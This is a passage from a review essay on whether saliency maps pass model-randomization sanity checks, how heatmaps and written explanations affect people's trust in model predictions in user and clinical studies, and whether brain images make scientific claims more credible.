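Guided Backpropagation passes these new tests, and so does the plain gradient. This refutes the strong claim that Guided Backpropagation maps are independent of the model. But for an ordinary photograph of a junco, the maps from the trained and untrained networks still look the same to a person. The two-object design also tests only whether a map finds the right object, not whether it shows which features of that object the network used. The altered panda raised that second problem, because its map stayed the same when the network began classifying it as a busby.

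Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the test, even when done carefully, may be too weak to choose between methods. They don't conclude that Guided Backpropagation is a good method. Their own evidence is example maps judged by eye, although it is easier to see whether a baboon is lit up than whether a bird's outline has changed slightly.

### The verdict depends on the model and the data

Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, ran the test on an Inception network for photographs and on BERT, a language model they had trained further to judge whether a film review was positive or negative. They focused on Integrated Gradients and computed it both with and without the final multiplication by the input.

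On photographs, the version with the multiplication kept the structure of the image as the weights became random. Without it, the maps looked random from about the third step, and their structural similarity (SSIM) to the original was roughly half as high. The signed rank correlation, however, barely differed between the two versions, dropping to nearly zero for both as soon as the last layer was random.

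On text, both versions changed immediately. BERT represents each token by a long list of numbers, and Integrated Gradients gives every number its own importance. The researchers add these up to get one score per token, and positive and negative values largely cancel. Multiplying by the input therefore doesn't leave the visible outline that it leaves in a photograph. This partly supports the original study, because it confirms that the surviving bird comes from the input. But it also means that a method that fails the test on photographs won't necessarily fail it on text. The averaged results covered only ten examples.

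The result of a randomization test also depends on the model. Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, tested four saliency methods on three networks that locate objects in photographs. They scored the maps against a checklist, giving higher scores to maps that changed more under randomization. All four methods scored 7 on EfficientDet-D0, but two versions of Guided Backpropagation scored 1 on Faster R-CNN.

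Guided Backpropagation did well on EfficientDet-D0 because it differs from the plain gradient only at ReLUs, and this network has none, so the two methods are the same there. On Faster R-CNN, randomizing the weights produced a checkerboard pattern in the maps, and the repeated pattern raised their SSIM similarity scores even when it had shifted across the image. Any claim that Guided Backpropagation fails therefore has to specify the network.

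### Noise gets the best score

The original test counts a larger change as a better result, which favours noisy maps. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, show this from the formula for SSIM. For two patches $A$ and $B$, taken from the same place in two maps, the score is

$$\mathrm{SSIM}(A,B)=L\cdot\frac{C+2\,\mathrm{cov}(A,B)}{C+\mathrm{var}(A)+\mathrm{var}(B)}$$

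where $L$ compares the average brightness of the two patches and equals 1 when they match, $\mathrm{cov}$ and $\mathrm{var}$ stand for covariance and variance, and $C$ is a small constant. Two identical patches score 1. If the patches are independent noise, the covariance is about zero and the fraction nearly vanishes. With both variances at 0.04 and $C$ at 0.001, for example, it is $0.001/0.081$, or about 0.01. A method that draws fresh noise every time would thus get an almost perfect score.

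Gradients in deep ReLU networks look a lot like noise. The plain gradient might therefore do well on the randomization test because it depends on the weights, or because its maps are noisy to begin with, and SSIM can't distinguish these two explanations.

Binder and colleagues started from a conflict between the randomization test and a second kind of test. In the second, they took the 30 patches that a map ranked highest, replaced them one by one with blurred copies, and measured how far the network's confidence fell. If the map finds the important patches, confidence should fall quickly. Over 1,000 ImageNet photographs, Guided Backpropagation and several versions of Layer-wise Relevance Propagation did substantially better on this test than the plain gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients. Both methods do worse than the other three in the randomization test.

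The blurring test has its own weaknesses. Binder and colleagues acknowledge that partly blurred photographs are unrealistic and that other alterations would give different results. A drawing of edges might also score well on this test, because blurring removes edges and the network needs them. Several of the researchers had helped invent Layer-wise Relevance Propagation, so they had a stake in the outcome, but the argument about SSIM is mathematical and holds regardless.

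### A half-random network still looks at the bird

Binder and colleagues also object to randomizing from the top down. While only the upper layers are random, the lower ones still extract the features they learned. If the lower layers don't respond to a patch of lake or grass, that patch cannot affect the layers above, whatever their weights are. A faithful map must leave the patch dark both before and after randomization.

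Strong activations also tend to stay influential when they pass through randomized layers. Suppose one group of activations is at least ten times as large as another group with the same number of activations, and the next layer's weights are drawn at random from a bell curve centered on zero. By a theorem in the paper, when the large group pushes a neuron up, the chance that the small group pushes it up at least as much is at most about 3%. If the trained lower layers respond strongly to the bird's head, the head will probably dominate the output of the random layers too.

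Randomization changes some networks even less. ResNets contain skip connections, which copy a layer's input past the layer and add it to the output. When Binder and colleagues randomized one layer of a ResNet, the scores for the 1,000 classes stayed clearly correlated with the original ones. A saliency map that changed completely would have exaggerated the change in the model.

These arguments explain why a good map may change only partly. They are not a full defense of Guided Backpropagation, whose maps still closely resemble the photograph when every layer is random and no trained features remain. Even if the random upper layers still use the bird's head, that doesn't explain why the trained network answered "junco" rather than "finch".

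### Two repaired tests rank the methods differently

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to repair the test. They list preprocessing among its problems, along with the layer order and the similarity measure. The original study rescaled each map by its smallest and largest values, so a single extreme pixel could change the brightness of all the others. If a map's values run from 0 to 4, a pixel with a value of 2 appears at half brightness, but if one stray pixel reaches 400, the same pixel is almost black. Dividing by the typical size of all the values, as Binder and colleagues do, makes maps easier to compare.

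The first repair, Smooth MPRT (for "model parameter randomisation test"), removes noise before comparing maps. It averages each map over 50 slightly altered copies of the image, and it randomizes the network's layers from the bottom up. As Binder and colleagues' argument predicts, similarity scores rose for the gradient-based methods, meaning these methods did worse, and hardly changed for Guided Backpropagation. But the largest gap between methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 on another, so the noise that averaging removes accounts for about a tenth of the gap.

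The second repair, Efficient MPRT, stops comparing maps pixel by pixel. It randomizes the whole network at once and asks how much more complex the map has become:

$$q=\frac{\xi(\hat e)-\xi(e)}{\xi(e)},\qquad \xi(e)=-\sum_{i=1}^{B}p_i\log p_i$$

Here $e$ is the original map, $\hat e$ is the map from the random network, and $p_i$ is the share of pixels with values in the $i$-th of $B$ bins. The complexity $\xi$ is the entropy, which is high when the values are spread over many bins. Hedström and colleagues expect a faithful map to become more disordered when the model does. This measure ranks Guided Backpropagation above the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, reversing the original order.

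The formula doesn't depend on where the pixels are, so the reversal is less contradictory than it looks. The example below uses six-pixel maps and puts each distinct value in its own bin.

| Map | Pixel values | Entropy | Score $q$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0.64 | – |
| The bright pixels move to the other end | 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.64 | 0 |
| The bright pixels stay, but one is dimmer | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0.5, 1 | 0.87 | 0.36 |

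Under Efficient MPRT, a map gets no credit for pointing to a completely different place after the network's weights are randomised, and a map that still outlines the same object gets a good score. Guided Backpropagation can therefore do well on the test while still producing a recognisable bird from random weights.

Hedström and colleagues also included a method that assigns importance at random, which ought to rank last. Efficient MPRT ranked it lower than the original test did, but in some settings Layer-wise Relevance Propagation, Grad-CAM or SmoothGrad scored slightly below it. The researchers measured each test's reliability by checking whether it gave steady results under small disturbances and reacted to large ones. On a scale from 0 to 1, all three tests scored between about 0.52 and 0.74. At least one of the repaired versions scored higher than the original in each of 16 comparisons,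 though often by less than the margin of error.

Both groups reach a similar practical conclusion. Binder and colleagues would use the test only to check whether randomization changes a map at all, not to rank the methods that pass. Hedström and colleagues report that every method they tested passes by this standard, including Guided Backpropagation. Guided Backpropagation failed in the original study, which required a substantial change. Much of the disagreement about this method is over how much a map must change to pass, and no one has justified a particular threshold.

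### Some of the picture may come from the architecture

Even an untrained network preserves much of an image's structure, so a map that changes little when the network's weights are randomized may accurately show how this kind of network handles the image. It misleads only a viewer who thinks it shows what the network learned.

In *Two Black Boxes, One Solver*, Afifi (2026) tried to measure how much of a model's saliency comes from its architecture. The models plan delivery routes for 50 customers by choosing one stop at a time. Afifi used gradients to find the location that mattered most to each choice, disturbed it, and counted how often the model's choice changed. He repeated the procedure on copies with random weights to get a baseline.

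| Type of network | Choice changed, trained weights | Choice changed, random weights | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention-based | 47% | 27% | about 1.7 |
| Graph-based | 49% | 12% | about 4.2 |
| Graph-based, with specialised sub-networks | 47% | 14% | about 3.5 |

The trained models look almost the same in this comparison, and the difference between them shows only in the random copies. Afifi concludes that part of the attention-based network's saliency is "architectural rather than learned".

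That is plausible, but the 27% may reflect near-ties in the random network's choices more than its architecture. Disturbing the top location lowered the log-probability of the trained attention network's choice by 6.18 on average, and that of its random copy's choice by only 0.01. The random copy's options were probably so close that a small disturbance could change its choice. A random network also has inputs that influence it, and a faithful method should find them.

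### A pass is weak evidence

Passing a randomization test shows that the weights affect the map, but not that they do so in a way that explains anything. A program could seed a random-number generator with a network's weights and use the output to colour the pixels. Any change to the weights would completely change the map, so it would get nearly the best possible SSIM score, but a viewer would learn nothing about the network from it.

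| Result | What follows | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| The map stays the same when all the weights are random. | On this image, the map can't help anyone tell a trained model from a ruined one. | It might change on images with several objects, and it may describe the architecture correctly. |
| The map changes. | The method depends on the weights. | The change may be noise, or the map may misrepresent what the weights do. |
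| The map changes more than another method's map. | Very little. | Either method may be the more faithful one. |

The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) calls the test a necessary condition that even the most naive method should satisfy. This requirement is right for debugging a model or auditing what it learned, but too strong for uses that don't depend on training, such as cropping photographs. Passing the test is not sufficient for any use.

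Researchers still run the test routinely, but they differ in how much they conclude from it. *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) introduces a new saliency method and randomizes the network from the top, from the bottom and one layer at a time. The maps change in all three cases, and the paper concludes only that the method depends on the learned weights. Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2025), in *Disentangling Visual Transformers*, go further. Their image classifier computes a class score by adding up contributions from separate patches, so it produces its own heatmap. After randomization, the correlations with the original maps fell below 0.5, and the researchers took this as a sign that the highlighted regions "are indeed what the model sees". The test can't support that conclusion, but they have better evidence in the classifier's design and in an experiment where uncovering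 patches in the map's order restored the classifier's confidence faster than uncovering them in Grad-CAM's order.

In other work, near-perfect scores led researchers to doubt the test. *How a Model's Architecture and Performance Influences Explainability* (Göller, Amjad and colleagues, 2026) applied the original test and both repaired versions to Grad-CAM on 90 saved models, with accuracies from about 10% to 80%. Grad-CAM's scores were zero or very small throughout, and the paper treats lower scores as better. The researchers attributed these scores to the known problem with noise and concluded that the tests are unsuited to Grad-CAM. But Smooth MPRT was designed to deal with noise, and Grad-CAM's maps are smooth. In the original study they kept a high SSIM after randomization, which means they looked almost unchanged, while the low scores in the 2026 paper imply that they changed almost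 completely.

Göller and colleagues also tested CRAFT, a method that explains an image through recurring visual concepts. On two of their three architectures, its Smooth MPRT scores got worse as the models became more accurate. A method's result can therefore depend on how long the model has trained, as well as on the photograph, the network and the measure.

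## Do heatmaps make people trust a model more than they should?

Heatmaps sometimes lead people to trust a model more than they should, but many experiments have found no effect, and one found a large effect in the opposite direction. In a test with hotel reviews, even randomly highlighted words made people follow a model's predictions more often. In a test with mammograms, radiologists followed bad advice about half as often when a heatmap came with it. The results depend on the task, whether the model is right, and what the researchers mean by trust.

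### Stated trust, agreement and accuracy

Researchers measure trust in several ways, and these can give opposite results. Stated trust is what people report in a questionnaire. Agreement is how often people follow the model's prediction, or how close their own answer comes to it, and many papers call this trust. Accuracy is how often people get the right answer with the model's help.

People should nearly always agree with a model that is nearly always right, so high agreement is a mistake only when people also follow the model's wrong answers. In the invented example below, a model answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 70 right.

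| | Follows the model when it is right (of 70) | Follows the model when it is wrong (of 30) | Agreement | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No map | 60 | 15 | 75% | 75% |
| A map that only persuades | 66 | 24 | 90% | 72% |
| A map that informs | 66 | 12 | 78% | 84% |

The persuasive map raises agreement by 15 points and lowers accuracy, while the informative map raises agreement by only 3 points and accuracy by 9. Stated trust, as measured by a questionnaire, might well rise by the same amount for both.

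### Words highlighted at random

Showing people fake highlights directly tests whether highlights persuade regardless of their content. Lai and Tan (2019) did this with text in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*. They asked workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to decide whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Workers without help got 51.1% right, about what random guessing would achieve. A simple classifier that adds up a learned weight for each word got 87% right on the same reviews.

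Each condition had 80 workers, and each worker judged 20 reviews. Some workers saw only the classifier's prediction. Others also saw the ten most heavily weighted words in the review shaded in blue, with darker shades for larger weights. Another group saw ten randomly chosen words highlighted.

Workers followed the prediction 78.7% of the time with the real highlights and 73.4% of the time with the random ones. Both kinds raised agreement significantly above its level with the prediction alone. The accuracy figures allow a rough estimate of that level. Workers who saw only the prediction were right 61.9% of the time. A worker is right after following a correct prediction or rejecting a wrong one, so if workers followed both kinds equally often, at a rate $t$, then

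$$0.87\,t + 0.13\,(1-t) = 0.619, \qquad t \approx 0.66$$

By this estimate, random highlights raised agreement by about 7 points and real highlights by about 13. More than half of the effect therefore required no information about the classifier at all. (Workers probably followed correct predictions slightly more often than wrong ones, which would make the share larger still.)

Calling this overtrust needs qualification, because the classifier was far more accurate than the workers. Anyone who had followed it blindly would have beaten every group in the experiment. Real highlights raised workers' accuracy from 61.9% to 72.5%. But random highlights gave workers no reason to trust the classifier, and the same push to follow it would have hurt them if it had been less accurate than they were.

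The real highlights also didn't clearly help workers spot the classifier's mistakes. Workers followed correct predictions more often than wrong ones in every condition, but the difference was statistically significant with random highlights and not with real ones.

Agreement also rose when Lai and Tan falsely told workers that the classifier was right about 50% of the time, compared with giving no figure. The increase disappeared when they explained that this meant 5 times out of 10. So the random highlights may have raised agreement less through what they showed than by making the system seem serious.

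### Faulty maps in an age-guessing task

Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020), in *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*, ran a comparable test with photographs. Their 1,058 participants, also from Mechanical Turk, guessed people's ages from pictures of their faces. Most participants saw a neural network's guess before making their own, and some of these also saw a saliency map of one of three kinds:

- Real maps came from the network that had made the guess. The researchers used Integrated Gradients and took absolute values. The maps were brightest around the eyes and along lines in the face.
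- Spurious maps came from another network, which the researchers had trained on photographs where the brightness of the background gave away the age. These maps often lit up the background as well as the face.
- Random maps came from no network at all. They were blobs near the edge of the photograph.

All three kinds appeared next to guesses from the same network, so only the map differed.

| What participants saw | Average error of their guesses (years) | Average rating of the maps (out of 7) |
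|---|---|---|
| The photograph only | 10.0 | – |
| The network's guess | 8.4 | – |
| The guess and a real map | 8.0 | 5.37 |
| The guess and a spurious map | 8.5 | 5.05 |
| The guess and a random map | 8.7 | 4.71 |

Seeing the network's guess improved participants' accuracy, but the maps made no significant difference. In another condition, the researchers gave the network a name, Pat, and a cartoon portrait. Participants in that condition had an average error of 8.0 years, the same as those who saw real maps.

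Chu and colleagues measured agreement as the distance between the participant's guess and the network's. Faulty maps did not significantly increase that distance, even when the network's guess was poor. But the experiment can't rule out a moderate effect. The confidence intervals are wide enough that random maps could have moved guesses almost 1.5 years further from the network's, and real maps could have moved them about 1.1 years closer. Either change would have been 30 to 40% of the usual distance.

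The ratings come from a single question that asked both whether the maps were easy to understand and whether they seemed reasonable. A map that highlights a blob in the corner can be easy to understand without seeming reasonable, so the random maps' rating of 4.71 may overstate how reasonable people found them. Some participants noticed the problem, including one who wrote that the network had done badly at recognising faces but "the ages sound mostly correct so i sort of went with it".

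That comment may explain why this result differs from the one with hotel reviews. Most people can tell whether an age looks about right for a face, so they can check the network's answer without the map. Nobody could check the hotel review answers this way, so the highlights were one of the few clues available. In the age task, the maps didn't inflate trust, but even an obviously bad map did little to reduce it.

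### What 68 user studies found

Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, reviewed 68 user studies of saliency maps for images, from 52 publications. The review covers people's behavior, including their accuracy and agreement, but not their stated trust, because people often give high ratings to explanations that don't help them.

Forty-seven of the studies compared saliency maps with no explanation. Of these, 33 (70.2%) reported a null effect, 26 (55.3%) a beneficial one and 14 (29.8%) a harmful one. The shares add up to more than 100% because one study can report different results for different conditions. In these counts, a small benefit in one condition counts the same as a large benefit in every condition, and barely half of all 68 studies reported statistical tests of their performance data.

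Only nine studies in the review measured agreement, but they found fairly consistently that maps made people agree with the model more. In several experiments, this happened without making people more accurate. People tend to infer that a model is right when its map highlights the informative part of the image. Maehigashi and colleagues found that well-placed maps led participants to agree with the model whether or not it was correct. Cau and colleagues found that maps made people agree more with the model's low-confidence predictions and less with its high-confidence ones.

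The benefits were clearest when people had to examine the model itself, especially to check whether it relied on something it shouldn't. In experiments led by Adebayo, who also led the 2018 randomization study, participants said whether they would recommend a model for sale. With saliency maps, they were less likely to recommend a biased model and more likely to recommend a normal one, although they didn't fully reject the biased one.

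This benefit depended on what was wrong with the model. The maps helped when a model had learned a misleading association, such as one between an object and its background, but not when the researchers had reset some of its weights. In that case, participants tended to ignore the maps and look only at the predicted labels. This matters for the randomization tests, because a map that changes when the weights are damaged helps people only if they pay attention to the change.

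Maps rarely helped when the task was to classify an image. Two studies did report benefits in simple classification, but both used very weak baselines. One compared people who had maps with random guessing, and the other compared image parts chosen by a saliency method with parts chosen at random. According to Müller, maps rarely help with classification because they show where the relevant area is, which is often not what people need to know. For example, someone who can't tell two species of bird apart won't learn much from a bright patch on the wing.

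### Physicians and wrong advice

Even without a picture, wrong advice from an AI system misleads physicians too, although they know far more about their task than online workers do. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. When a suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. Any study of heatmaps in medicine has to separate the effect of the map from the much larger effect of the advice.

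Physicians can also make mistakes when an AI system fails to mark something. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) describes a 2026 experiment in which radiologists read 60 mammograms, including 14 with a cancer that the AI missed. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that the typical reader's sensitivity, or share of cancers found, fell from 71% to 39% in such cases. The radiologists also spent less time on these images. A heatmap that leaves an important area dark could have the same effect. Müller cites a study in which chess players tended to overlook features that the map had failed to highlight.

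RSNA's *Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions* (November 2024) describes a study in which 220 physicians, 132 of them radiologists, each read eight chest X-rays with suggestions from a simulated AI assistant. The study compared two ways of explaining the suggestions: a local explanation, which put a box around the suspicious area, and a global explanation, which showed similar images from earlier cases.

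| | Accuracy with a box on the image | Accuracy with similar earlier cases |
|---|---|---|
| The AI was right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| The AI was wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |

Boxes raised physicians' accuracy by 7.5 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 2.5 points when it was wrong. If these figures held in general, boxes would improve physicians' average accuracy whenever the AI was right more than a quarter of the time. The figures in the bottom row are more alarming, because with either kind of explanation, physicians got only about one case in four right when the AI was wrong.

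Physicians were also more likely to agree with the AI when they saw boxes, and they decided faster, whether or not the AI was right. The researchers call this speed "simple trust". It differs from stated trust and from agreement, since a physician can also reject advice quickly. Every physician saw an explanation, so the comparison can't show whether boxes are better or worse than no explanation. The AI was also simulated, so the experiment tested the effect of marking a region of an image, which is only one part of what a saliency map does.

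Marks on an image can help people read it. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts* describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which AI annotations significantly improved how well internal medicine and emergency physicians read chest X-rays. Radiologists improved slightly.

### Explanations in words misled clinicians more than heatmaps

*Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) included the condition that the chest X-ray study with boxes lacked. Its participants were 85 doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays but weren't radiologists. Each judged 80 X-rays with an AI suggestion, such as "pneumonia". The suggestion came alone for 20 X-rays, with a Grad-CAM heatmap for 20, with a written explanation for 20, and with both for 20. The suggestions were right 70% of the time. The researchers registered their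 plan in advance, which made it harder to pick favourable results afterwards.

Accuracy across all the X-rays did not differ significantly between the four conditions. But when the AI's suggestion was wrong, accuracy was 6.2 points lower with a written explanation alone than with a heatmap alone, and 7.3 points lower than with both. Participants agreed with the AI 67.3% of the time with written explanations, compared with an average of 63.8% for the other types of explanation.

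The clinicians' preferences didn't match their performance. On average, they ranked written explanations best of the four conditions and heatmaps last, slightly below no explanation. They also estimated that the AI was 17% less accurate with heatmaps than with written explanations, although it was equally accurate with both. Written explanations would therefore have scored best in a survey of stated trust, even though they misled the clinicians most.

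Kayser and colleagues also asked three expert radiologists to rate how much of each explanation was medically correct. A heatmap could highlight the right area when the suggestion was wrong, or a useless area when the suggestion was right. In both kinds of mismatch, heatmaps lowered accuracy by 4.9 points compared with no explanation. When the quality of the explanation matched that of the suggestion, clinicians did best with text and heatmap together.

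Clinicians seem to have used the quality of the heatmap as a clue to whether the suggestion was right. This is sensible if a model's heatmaps look worse when the model is wrong. But some methods produce a good-looking map almost regardless of what the model does. Guided Backpropagation, for example, still produced an image of a panda when the network had changed its answer to a busby. A map like that would reassure a clinician equally whether the model was right or wrong. *Fool Me Once?* tested only Grad-CAM, so the effect of such maps on clinicians is an inference.

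### Heatmaps that halved automation bias

In a 2026 study in *European Radiology*, Pesapane and colleagues found that heatmaps can considerably reduce automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's recommendation without checking it. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes the study's design and results.

Six breast radiologists, two each with low, medium and high experience, read 200 mammograms three times, with at least a month between sessions. They worked first without help, then with an AI recommendation, and then with the recommendation and a Grad-CAM heatmap. In 30% of cases, the researchers secretly made the recommendation wrong but believable by shifting it one category on a scale of how suspicious the image looked.

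In half of the altered cases, the radiologists saw the recommendation before making their own decision. They followed the false recommendation in 65 of 180 readings (36.1%) without heatmaps and in 32 of 180 (17.8%) with them. In the other half, they assessed the case first and then saw the recommendation. They abandoned a correct assessment for the false recommendation in 33.9% of readings without heatmaps and in 17.2% with them.

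These figures measure how often radiologists agreed with wrong advice, which is close to what people usually mean by trusting a model too much. Among the least experienced radiologists, the rate of following false recommendations fell by more than half, from 41.7% to 20.0%. The most experienced were less susceptible to begin with, but they still followed about one in six false recommendations when they had heatmaps. On cases the researchers had not altered, accuracy was 86.2% without help and 90.1% with the AI and heatmaps.

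The study makes the right kind of comparison, but it included only six radiologists at one hospital, and its design may have favoured the heatmaps. The session with heatmaps apparently came last, and by then the radiologists may have grown more suspicious of an AI that was wrong 30% of the time. The odds of following a false recommendation fell by 44% in the adjusted analysis, while the raw counts imply a fall of about 62%.

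The researchers produced the errors by changing the recommendations by hand, which may matter even more. The heatmaps probably still came from the unaltered model, so they would have fitted the original recommendation and could clash with the false one in a way a radiologist might notice. When a real model makes a mistake, the same computation produces both the mistake and the heatmap, so the two are more likely to fit together. *Fool Me Once?* used a model's own errors and found that a good heatmap next to a wrong suggestion made clinicians less accurate.

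The two experiments' results are more similar than their headlines suggest. In both, people seem to have compared the heatmap with the advice and become more cautious when the two didn't match. Whether this protects them in practice depends on how often a model's heatmap looks wrong when its answer is wrong.

### Adding generated text to explanatory charts

People increasingly see explanatory pictures together with text from a language model, and the text has its own effect. Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) recruited 128 people online in August 2026 for *Can AI Help Explain AI?* and showed them seven explanatory pictures, including a heatmap over a circuit board and one over the words of a biography. Everyone saw each picture twice, once alone and once with an explanation by GPT-5.6 Sol. After each viewing, they rated from 1 to 5 how well they understood the model and how much they trusted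 its prediction.

The text raised perceived understanding from 3.61 to 3.96 and stated trust from 3.76 to 4.01. Both increases were highly significant and appeared in all seven scenarios. They were largest among people with the least experience of such pictures. Most of the rise in trust was associated with the rise in perceived understanding, which suggests that people trusted the prediction more because they felt they understood the model, though the design can't prove that the feeling of understanding came first.

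The main results are all self-ratings. Participants didn't have to predict what the model would do or decide when to overrule it, so the results don't show whether they understood it better or whether the extra trust was deserved. The clinicians in *Fool Me Once?* preferred written explanations too, and these made them more likely to follow wrong advice.

Besides describing the picture, the text gave performance figures, which the researchers had asked the language model to include where available. For the circuit board, it reported that heatmaps had raised inspectors' rate of finding defects from 82.0% to 93.0% in an earlier study. Lai and Tan found that merely stating a model's accuracy makes people follow it more, so part of the increase in trust may come from these figures. All the participants saw the pictures, so the experiment also can't show how much trust the pictures themselves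 produced.

### Would researchers make the same mistakes?

Most of these experiments tested people quite unlike interpretability researchers. At least 62% of the studies in Müller's review used laypeople, and only about 6% used AI experts. In interviews, professional developers said that saliency maps helped them form hypotheses and notice when a model focused on something irrelevant. But Balayn and colleagues found that after seeing an apparent problem in a few examples, AI experts could stop looking for other problems. In a simple classification task, AI experts benefited no more from the maps than laypeople.

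In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) tested the group closest to researchers, showing gradient maps to 65 graduate students with at least a year's experience in computer vision. The maps came from three versions of a network: one with ordinary training, one with adversarial training, and one with adversarial training plus a step that blurs the activations inside the network. Adversarial training teaches a network to withstand tiny input changes designed to fool it, and tends to make gradient maps cleaner. The students didn't know which network had produced which map, and rated how much they agreed that they trusted the model's classification "based on this explanation".

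| Training | Accuracy on clothing pictures | Accuracy on small photographs | Stated trust (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.9% | 90.9% | 2.02 |
| Adversarial | 79.9% | 80.5% | 3.08 |
| Adversarial with blurring | 80.3% | 80.8% | 3.14 |

The students trusted the networks that were about 10 points less accurate more. They said the ordinary network's maps were too noisy and the blurred network's maps matched the object better. The cleaner maps were hardly more faithful by the researchers' own measure, which removes the pixels that a map ranks highest and checks how much the network's performance drops. The score rose from 0.22 for the ordinary network to 0.23 for the blurred one on the clothing pictures, and from 0.20 to 0.24 on the photographs.

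This is good evidence that technically trained people respond to how clean a map looks, but weaker evidence that they trust models too much. Adversarial training makes a network much harder to mislead with altered inputs, which is a real reason to trust it, though the students couldn't have known this. Even the best maps scored only slightly above the middle of the scale, so the students weren't very trusting. They may have trusted the ordinary network too little, since its maps used the plain gradient, a method that passes the original randomization test.

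Trusting a network's prediction also differs from believing a claim about how the network made it. A radiologist decides whether an image shows cancer, and a biopsy can show whether the radiologist is right. An interpretability researcher might claim that a network identifies juncos by their heads, usually with no independent record to check the claim against. Someone could reject the network's answer and still believe that it relied on the head. Most of the experiments didn't measure whether people believed claims of this kind.

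A few studies came closer. Müller describes an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which participants had to work out whether a model had used the content of an image or a caption printed on it. They couldn't always tell from the saliency maps. The researchers knew which the model relied on, so they could score the participants' beliefs about the mechanism as right or wrong. This is hard to do for a large language model, because the mechanism is what researchers are trying to discover.

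Researchers also work under different conditions from the clinicians in *Fool Me Once?*, who spent about 40 seconds on an X-ray and could only look at the heatmap. A researcher can spend weeks on one picture and test it by changing the network's activations. But researchers often choose which pictures to pursue and publish, and they may want a particular explanation to be true. Training might protect them, as experience partly protected the radiologists, but these experiments can't show how much. Psychologists have come closer to the right experiment with brain images, by giving people the same scientific claim with and without a picture.

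## Do brain images make scientific claims more credible?

Brain images do little or nothing to make a scientific claim more credible when the text beside them already describes the findings. Psychologists first reported that the images did add credibility, and for several years other researchers cited them as a standard example of pictures that distort people's judgment. Later experiments with nearly 2,000 people found an effect about a quarter of the original size, which may be zero. Irrelevant neuroscience in the text has a clearer effect on credibility, mostly among people who haven't studied the brain.

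### Three experiments with students

Functional MRI (fMRI) tracks brain activity indirectly, through changes in blood oxygen. McCabe and Castel (2007), in *Seeing is believing*, tested whether fMRI images persuade people. They wrote three short news articles about made-up brain studies and put a reasoning error in each. One article reported that watching television and doing arithmetic both activate the temporal lobe, and concluded that watching television improves people's maths. The others claimed that meditation enhances creative thought and that video games benefit attention.

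Each student read all three articles, one with a brain image, one with a bar graph of the same result and one with no picture. After each article, students rated how far they agreed with three statements, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 4 (strongly agree). The important one was "The scientific reasoning in the article made sense". The other two were that the article was well written and that the title described the results well.

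| Students | What the brain image competed with | What students judged | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 156 | A bar graph, or no picture | Whether the scientific reasoning made sense | 0.26 |
| 128 | A topographical map | Whether the scientific reasoning made sense | 0.20 |
| 108 | No picture | Whether brain imaging can work as a lie detector | 0.40 |

The effect size here is the difference between two average ratings divided by the typical spread of the ratings. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

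In the experiment with 156 students, the reported statistics imply that the brain image raised the rating of the article's reasoning by about 0.15 points compared with a bar graph or no image. The bar graph didn't raise that rating, but students rated the writing higher with either kind of picture, at 2.92 with a brain image and 2.90 with a bar graph, against 2.77 with neither.

Brain images may have scored higher than bar graphs only because they are more colourful and complex. McCabe and Castel therefore compared them with topographical maps, which show brain activity in similar colours but are harder to recognise as a brain. The brain image scored higher again, with a test statistic of 1.85. They counted this as significant, but the usual two-sided test requires about 1.98, so the evidence that more than colour and complexity mattered is weak.

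The last experiment used a real article from the BBC's website, "Brain Scans Can Detect Criminals", which had no mistakes in its reasoning. Half of the students saw it with a brain image. Students then said whether they agreed "with the conclusion that brain imaging can be used as a lie detector". The image raised agreement by 0.26 points on a four-point scale, but it had no effect on how well students thought the title summed up the results. Half of the copies included a paragraph in which a researcher criticised the conclusion, but this did not significantly change agreement.

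McCabe and Castel wrote that their effect was not large, but others described it less carefully. *On the (non)persuasive power of a brain image* (Michael, Newman and colleagues, 2013) quotes writers in an education journal who said that brain images make educators and scientists more likely to believe what they read, although McCabe and Castel had tested only undergraduates.

### Did the brain image contain more evidence?

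McCabe and Castel described their pictures as "informationally equivalent". Farah and Hook objected in 2013 that the bar graph gave only the total activity in the temporal lobe, while the brain image also showed where in the lobe the activity was and what shape it had.

An invented example with the temporal lobe divided into four areas shows why this matters.

| Task | Area 1 | Area 2 | Area 3 | Area 4 | Height of the bar |
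|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watching television | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Arithmetic, if it uses the same areas | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Arithmetic, if it uses different areas | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 20 |

All three bars are the same height, so the bar graph can't show whether the two tasks use the same part of the lobe, as a brain image can. The article argued from the similarity of activity in the two tasks, so a student who found the argument stronger after seeing two matching patches was responding to evidence. The topographical map has a similar weakness because it shows location less precisely than fMRI does.

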